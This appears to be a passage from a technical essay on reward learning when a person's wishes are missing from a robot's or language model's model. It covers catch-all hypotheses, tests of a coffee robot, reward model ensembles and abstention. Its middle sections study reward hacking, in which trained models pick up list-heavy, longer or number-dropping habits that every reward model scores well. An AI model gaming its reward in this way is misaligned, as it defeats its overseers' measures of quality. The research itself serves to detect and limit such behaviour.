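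Another objection, due to Mahtani, is that the rule is not well defined until someone says which statements it covers. For example, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat, and you hear singing in the shower. As far as you know, the singer must be Bob or the landlord, so you give "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" the same probability. Then you realize that there may be a second tenant, who could be the singer. "A tenant is singing" is now more probable than "Bob is singing", so you cannot keep both statements in their old ratio to "the landlord is singing".

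In the cup example, a robot with only A and B on its list treats "the person wants B" and "the person wants something other than the short path" as the same statement, eight times as probable as A. With the four hypotheses of the first table, B is still eight times as probable as A, but "something other than the short path" is about 58 times as probable as A. A catch-all prevents this confusion because it covers wishes other than the short path from the start, so the robot never has to treat the two statements as the same.

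*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) responds to Mahtani's cases by separating two stages. An agent must first settle how its old statements relate to the new, larger set of possibilities, and only then ask how to extend its probabilities to that set. This is sound advice for a designer, because "B" may mean "cares about the laptop and nothing else" or "cares about the laptop, whatever else", and the two tables above depend on which meaning is intended.

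De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the ordinary Bayesian theory instead. She rejects critics' claim that catch-all propositions are defective, and holds that awareness growth is learning to make finer distinctions among possibilities that were there all along. The second table fits this description well, because each old objective splits into two.

Others have loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out possibilities that the agent had taken seriously. Schipper (2025) shows, in a preliminary note, that an agent with even slightly less than full confidence in its prior may not look like a reverse Bayesian, because it may switch to another prior it had held in reserve when it becomes aware of something new. Steele and Stefánsson's own proposal lets any ratio shift when the possibilities change, but Aronowitz objects that it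 has so many degrees of freedom that it is hard to see what would count against it.

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, finds that the standard arguments for conditioning on evidence do not settle how to respond to awareness growth. They all support the same rule for evidence but several different rules for awareness growth, so the designer is free to choose. The most defensible choice seems to be to go back to the time before the presses, ask which wishes can combine, and replay the log, mainly because this makes the old ratios depend on the evidence.

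### Asking a person to teach the feature

So far somebody has told the designer about height, and the designer has written the feature by hand. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, which Bobu and colleagues posted in 2020 and published in 2021, the robot gets the feature from the person directly. The steps are:

1. When $\hat\beta$, the estimate of how well the known features explain a push, falls below the threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it what it is missing.
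2. The person guides the arm through several *feature traces*. Each one starts where the missing feature is strongly present and ends where it is absent. For height, the person would move the cup from far above the desk down to the surface.
3. The robot trains a neural network to turn its raw measurements, such as the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, into a single number for the feature.
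4. It adds this number to its list of features, uses the original push to update all the weights, and plans a new path.

A trace provides a lot of training data because it is ordered. The feature should be higher at each point than at every later point, so a trace with ten recorded points yields 45 comparisons. The network $\phi$ gives each comparison between an earlier point $s$ and a later one $s'$ the probability

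$$P(s \text{ ranks above } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}},$$

and training adjusts $\phi$ to make the observed orderings probable. Ten such traces give 450 comparisons for a few minutes of work.

Bobu and colleagues' method needed less human data than the alternative at the time, which was to train a network to infer the whole reward from complete demonstrations of the task. The rewards it learned also generalized better to new situations. They tested the method on a real seven-jointed arm and in a user study in simulation. The advantage makes sense, since a full demonstration mixes everything the person cares about, while a trace isolates one thing. But the method requires a person who knows what is missing and can show it by moving an arm, which is easy for height but not for tact.

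The method doesn't need a catch-all hypothesis. A threshold on $\hat\beta$ triggers it, and adding the new feature doesn't transfer probability from any existing hypothesis. The traces also reduce the risk of double counting, because the robot learns the feature from them and uses the original push only to determine how much the feature matters and in which direction.

A catch-all would still have two uses here. First, it could prevent some unnecessary questions. A clumsy person with ordinary wishes can produce a low $\hat\beta$, and the robot will then ask them to teach a feature that does not exist. A robot that weighed "something is missing" against "this was a slip" might wait for a second odd push before asking. Second, a catch-all would preserve some doubt after the lesson. A network trained at one desk could have learned distance from a ceiling lamp instead of height, but once the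 push fits the enlarged list, $\hat\beta$ rises and the robot has no remaining doubt to act on. The robot in the first table keeps 8% on the possibility that the new objective is wrong too.

### Letting a language model propose it

A busy person may prefer not to teach at all, and researchers have begun to use language models to suggest missing features. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a robot learner that alternates between using a language model to propose features that would help explain a person's demonstrations and using standard inverse reinforcement learning to find weights for them. They report that the method can recognize when features are missing and define them without human input. In simulated and real environments, it learned rewards that generalized from a few demonstrations.

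The language model supplies background knowledge about what people usually mind, such as spilled coffee, which the robot's own sensors and features cannot provide. But it makes double counting easier than the feature traces do. The same demonstrations prompt a feature and set its weight, and a language model can find a plausible reason for almost any three pushes. The obvious check is to test the feature on pushes that weren't used to propose it.

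Aronowitz suggests that how an agent should accommodate a new theory may depend on where it came from, since some theories are learned from the evidence and others are thought up on a whim. The same goes for objectives. "Keep the cup low" should get more of the catch-all's probability if the person said it than if a language model listed it with four other guesses.

Suppose the five guesses are that the person wants the cup low, away from the lamp, out of a camera's view, below eye level, or close to a coaster on the desk. All five give a press a probability of 0.8. If the designer gives A, B and the five guesses equal priors of one seventh, then after three presses the robot is 99.6% sure that one of the guesses is right. It would have been almost as sure if the person had only been leaning on the arm. If the guesses instead share the 0.04 that L had, the same presses leave them with 77%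 between them, or about 15% each, and the catch-all with 8%. The robot lowers the cup in either case, because that suits all five guesses. But if the person goes on pushing in ways that none of the seven objectives explains, only a robot with a catch-all can shift probability away from all seven.

*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed list with candidate goals that an agent generates in ordinary language from its conversation with a person. The agent then has a language model simulate users with different intentions, and uses the simulated responses to infer how probable each candidate is. In tests with artificial user profiles, set in a text-based grocery shop and a simulated household, the agent did better than a baseline that did not track goals explicitly.

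An agent like this can represent "keep the cup low" as soon as anyone mentions it, which leaves far fewer wishes that it cannot express. But it still spreads its probability over the goals that someone has already mentioned. If nobody has mentioned the cup's height, three presses will again raise the probability of whichever listed goal fits them least badly, unless the agent has reserved some probability for a goal nobody has mentioned.

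## Testing whether reserved probability changes behaviour

A company that claims its robot allows for wishes nobody listed may point to a line of code that gives the catch-all a prior of 10%, but that line does not show that the catch-all ever changes what the robot does. A buyer or regulator judging the claim needs a copy of the system with settings they can change, and input from people whose wishes they know. They can then run four tests, starting with the one that takes the least work.

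The coffee robot starts with a probability of 0.45 on A (the short path), 0.45 on B (a path clear of the laptop) and 0.10 on a catch-all with a flat likelihood. After four pushes, it takes one of the two paths or stops and asks. With the earlier values of 1 for the right path and 0.6 for stopping, it asks whenever A and B both have a probability below 0.6.

The tester simulates 1,000 people who want A, 1,000 who want B, and 1,000 who want the cup carried low, an objective missing from the robot's model. The people who want A or B choose their pushes with the probabilities the robot's model assigns. The people who want the cup low press down 80% of the time and make each of the other two pushes 10% of the time. The results below are average counts calculated from these made-up probabilities.

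| Robot's settings | Asks, per 1,000 people who want the cup low | Asks, per 1,000 people who want A or B |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 692 | 60 |
| Catch-all removed | 205 | 37 |
| Prior on the catch-all 1% | 205 | 37 |
| Prior on the catch-all 5% | 692 | 60 |
| Prior on the catch-all 20% | 954 | 202 |
| Software adds a fourth type of push, which nobody makes | 205 | 37 |
| Both routes worth 0.4 under the catch-all | 205 | 37 |

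### Removing the catch-all

The tester sets the residual credence to zero, rescales the other probabilities to sum to one, and gives both versions of the robot the same pushes. If the robot plans with random numbers, both versions must use the same random numbers, or chance differences will look like an effect.

With the catch-all, the robot asks 692 of the people who want the cup low. Without it, the robot asks 205, so the catch-all changed the action for 487 people. Nearly all of the other 205 pressed down three times and once happened to shorten the path, which leaves A and B equally probable, so the robot would have asked them anyway. A company that reports only the 692 is crediting the catch-all with 205 cases where it didn't change the action.

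If removing the catch-all changes no action on any input, the catch-all has no influence, usually because it gives every action the same value. The tester can conclude this only after including input that fits none of the listed objectives. Among people who want A or B, removing the catch-all changes only about 2% of the robot's choices, which a small sample of routine trips could easily miss.

### Hiding a wish that the tester knows

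Next the tester measures how often the robot detects a wish that its model lacks. The designed robot asks 69% of the people who want the cup low. Among those it doesn't ask, it takes the detour for about 256 and the direct route for 52. Most of these misses come from people who pressed down three times and pushed away from the laptop once, which is enough to raise B to 66%.

Most of the robot's questions could be false alarms if most people's wishes are already on its list. If one worker in twenty has a wish that is not on the list, then among 1,000 workers the robot questions 69% of the 50 with a missing wish, or about 35, and 6% of the other 950, or about 57. Only 38% of its questions then concern a real omission, and workers may learn to ignore them.

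These figures overstate how well the robot would do with real people, because the simulated people who want A or B behave exactly as its model predicts. A harder test would use recorded pushes from real people with a known aim, as Bobu and colleagues did when they withheld a feature from their robot arm. The tester should also try several different wishes that the robot can't represent. Someone who wants the cup kept out of a patch of sunlight beside the laptop might push just like someone who cares about the laptop, and the robot would ask them only 7% of the time. That miss does no harm until the sun moves, so the tester should record how much each miss harms the person as well as how often misses happen.

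Hiding a wish is harder if the system contains a language model, because the model's training text probably mentions people who want cups carried low. The tester then needs a wish that ordinary text would not suggest.

### Checking what the robot learned

A robot can ask at the right moment and still have learned something false. For 743 of the 1,000 people who want the cup low, the robot ends up believing that B is more probable than A, although these people want neither. Removing the catch-all does not change this number, because the catch-all does not affect the ratio of A's probability to B's.

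The tester can show this by removing the option to ask. If nobody is in the office the next morning and the robot has to choose between the two routes, it takes the detour for all 743. The catch-all kept the robot from acting on the false lesson only while it could ask somebody.

A robot that also infers how consistently a person pushes does better here. After three pushes, it considers B about 1.2 times as probable as A, instead of eight times. A fair baseline is a robot that ignores the pushes. A system fails this test, however often it asks, if learning from people with a hidden wish makes it serve them worse than ignoring their pushes would.

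### Varying the numbers nobody can support

The tester now changes the prior, the likelihood and the values under the catch-all, and watches whether the decisions change with them.

Halving the prior on the catch-all from 10% to 5% doesn't change the robot's behaviour, but below about 4% the robot behaves exactly as if it had no catch-all. The evidence available to the desk robot's designer supported priors from well under 1% to perhaps 9%, so it cannot settle whether the catch-all would affect this robot's behaviour. Adding a fourth type of push that nobody makes also disables the catch-all, by lowering its flat likelihood as before. Raising the value of both routes under the catch-all from 0 to 0.4 disables it too.

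Changing one number at a time can mislead, because two changes may offset each other. With a prior of 20% and four types of push, for example, the robot is back at 692 questions and 60 false alarms. The tester should therefore try combinations of values across the whole range the designer can defend. If the decision stays the same, the exact numbers do not matter. If it changes, it depends on which numbers were chosen, and the tester should ask what evidence supports them.

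### How a catch-all fails in use

**The residual credence can shrink to almost nothing during ordinary use.** Suppose someone who wants the cup clear of the laptop pushes it 35 times away from the laptop, ten times down and five times along the short path. The residual credence falls below one in ten million. If the person then starts to want the cup low, they have to press down 32 times in a row before the robot asks. A hidden-wish test on a freshly started robot won't reveal this, so the tester should repeat the test after a long run of ordinary input. If the designer keeps the residual credence from falling below 5%, the robot asks after five presses.

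**The residual credence grows until the robot always asks.** Suppose a clumsy worker wants the cup clear of the laptop but pushes that way only 45% of the time, down 30% of the time and along the short path 25% of the time. The flat catch-all, which gives each push equal probability, predicts these pushes slightly better than B, the correct hypothesis. After about ten pushes the robot will typically start asking, and further pushes make it more confident that its list lacks the worker's objective, even though the list includes it. A test would show this as a false-alarm rate that rises with the number of pushes, when it should fall.

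**People can exploit reserved probability by feigning disagreement.** A worker who wants the desk to himself can stop the robot by pressing on its arm four times. If the robot then asks him what to do, he can tell it to stay where it is. The tester should play this worker and record how few pushes stop the robot and whom it consults. Having the robot ask the person waiting for the coffee instead removes much of the incentive to feign disagreement. Discounting people who object often would also work, but the robot would then ignore sincere objections based on wishes it cannot represent.

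*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) studies the related problem of learning what someone wants when an unknown part of their stated preferences is false. It assumes that the person's true reward function is in the hypothesis space. A robot with a catch-all cannot rely on that assumption, because answers that fit none of its explicit hypotheses may be false or may reflect a wish that those hypotheses leave out.

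If the reserved probability has no effect, the removal test shows this directly. The cause may be equal values, a tiny prior, or that the robot cannot learn anything more before it acts. In that last case, as in the off-switch game, only the robot's average payoffs matter, however widely the designer spreads them. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same result from the fact that a policy's value is linear in the rewards.

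### Groups of reward models

Developers of language models usually train a reward model rather than write down a list of objectives. They collect pairs of responses, have people choose the better one in each pair, and train the reward model to predict the choices by giving each response a score. They then train the language model to get high scores. If the language model finds responses that score well without being better, researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

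One defence is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a setup much like the hidden-wish test. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They used the labels to train groups of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for variance.

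When the language model generated up to 12,500 responses and kept the one with the highest combined score, groups of reward models improved the final result over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and by 70 to 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which reduced performance.

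Five reward models take more compute to train and run than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one model with three separate output layers performed about as well as three complete models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and turned each into five reward models for each of three tasks (summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully, and writing factually consistent news summaries). The 25 reward models for each size and task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on the Reddit and helpfulness tasks, two reward models built from different language models gave their highest scores to different responses out of sixteen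 more than half the time.

Groups of five reward models helped, especially when their members came from different original models. On the Reddit task, with the largest reward models, responses chosen by such a group beat the untuned model's responses 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for groups built from one original model and 85.3% for single reward models.

The researchers then found five habits that the language models had picked up during reinforcement learning and that the groups of reward models did not prevent. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training about half of the model's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the posts. Summaries trained for factual consistency got shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the group rewarded these habits, so the group did too.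 Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training moves the language model toward outputs far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

These experiments are about three years old and used small models, but the pattern has recurred. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) replaced a single language model judge with a group. The reward signal became smoother but still collapsed late in training, as it had with a single judge, because the trained model found templates of bad reasoning that most of the judges endorsed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models from different training runs mitigates reward hacking. The average still contains any error that all the models share.

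### Why disagreement misses a shared omission

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining scores are versions of one formula. If $r$ is the score of a randomly chosen member of the group, the combined score is

$$-\eta \log E\!\left[e^{-r/\eta}\right],$$

where $\eta$ sets the amount of caution. A very large $\eta$ gives the plain average and an $\eta$ near zero gives the lowest score. Subtracting a variance penalty is exact if the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 1 and two give it −1. The average is 0.6, the lowest score is −1, and with $\eta = 0.5$ the formula gives about −0.23.

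If all ten models give the response a score of 1, the formula gives 1 for every $\eta$, so more caution has no effect. The same thing happens when the models are missing an objective. If none of the ten has a feature for the height of a cup, each gives the same score to two paths that differ only in height, so the models don't differ in how they compare the paths.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the problem is general. Write each judge's score as the true quality of the response plus that judge's error, $r_j = q + e_j$. Pick any quantity $h$ that varies between responses and averages zero, such as how much people like the height of the cup. Add $h$ to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

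$$(q + h) + (e_j - h) = r_j.$$

Every score is the same as before, although the true quality is different. Any calculation from the scores, such as the average, minimum or spread, therefore gives the same result in both worlds. Determining which world the judges are in requires evidence from outside the group or an assumption about how the errors behave.

New human judgements can supply that evidence. If ten reward models all predict that people will split evenly between two paths, and people choose the lower path nine times in ten, the models share an omission. Such comparisons reveal only omissions that affect the pairs people are shown.

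Judges can share errors even when different companies built them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. Among ten judges made from five small open models, errors had an average correlation of 0.206. By a standard formula, the average of the ten was therefore about as informative as the average of $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.206)$, or about 3.5, independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right 91 to 93% of the time, the correlation was 0.56, and the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, as do models from the same developer.

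Groups of judges still help when their members make different errors. In a small audit by Afrin and Shihab, groups of five judges picked a correct answer to school mathematics problems 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges. None of the more elaborate ways of weighting the judges clearly beat the plain average.

Other recent work improves the uncertainty estimates themselves. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to give an interval for each score, with statistical guarantees on how often the interval is right. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers rewards where the reward models disagree with each other or the human annotators do, and reports almost no safety violations even with considerable noise in the annotations. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four common methods and found that none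 was best throughout and that larger models were more overconfident. By design, it did not train any language model with these methods. Good uncertainty scores cannot replace the removal test, because they do not show that the finished system writes anything different.

### Declining to answer and asking what is missing

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to the coffee robot's question is saying that it does not know or asking for clarification. Researchers call declining to answer "abstention", and whether a model abstains depends heavily on how its trainers score that response.

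Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and declining $a$. A model with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ if it answers, so it should answer when $p$ is above $(1 + a)/2$. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common choice $a = 0$ fixes the threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are. Setting $a = 0.2$ gives 60%, the same threshold as the coffee robot's. If declining scores as badly as a mistake, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four benchmarks and found that none rewarded declining.

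The reward for declining is therefore another number to vary. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied it and found that moderate rewards could cut wrong answers considerably without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model produces, so the reward has no effect if the model never declines during training.

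Trainers can instead leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calibrates the filter on questions with known answers. Suppose, for example, that a filter lets through 600 answers, of which 18 are wrong. The error rate is 3%, and a cautious upper estimate is about 4.1%. If the user tolerates 5%, trainers can loosen the filter until the upper estimate reaches 5%. The guarantee covers only errors that can be found by checking against the known answers, so it does not cover anything people want that is missing from those answers.

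A tester who compares these approaches should hold the answers fixed. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that models trained to abstain appeared to do better largely because they had become better at answering, not because they made better decisions about when to decline. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared training against a separate filter on Qwen3-14B. It reports progress in selecting answers but does not treat this as evidence of reliable abstention across datasets.

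A model that declines to answer is more useful if it also says what information is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for correct answers to answerable questions and, on unanswerable ones, for both declining and identifying the missing information. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions.

Researchers often need another language model to score such behaviour. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses one to decide whether each response counts as an abstention. A response that answers the question as written, without enough caveats, does not count. Such a judge may miss the same gap as the model it scores, so people should check a sample of its decisions.

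This kind of training also requires someone to know what is missing from each question, so the model may learn to notice only the kinds of gap its trainers thought of, such as a missing date or quantity. To test whether it notices other kinds, a tester can exclude one from training, such as all requests that don't say who will read the result, and then count how often the model asks about the reader.
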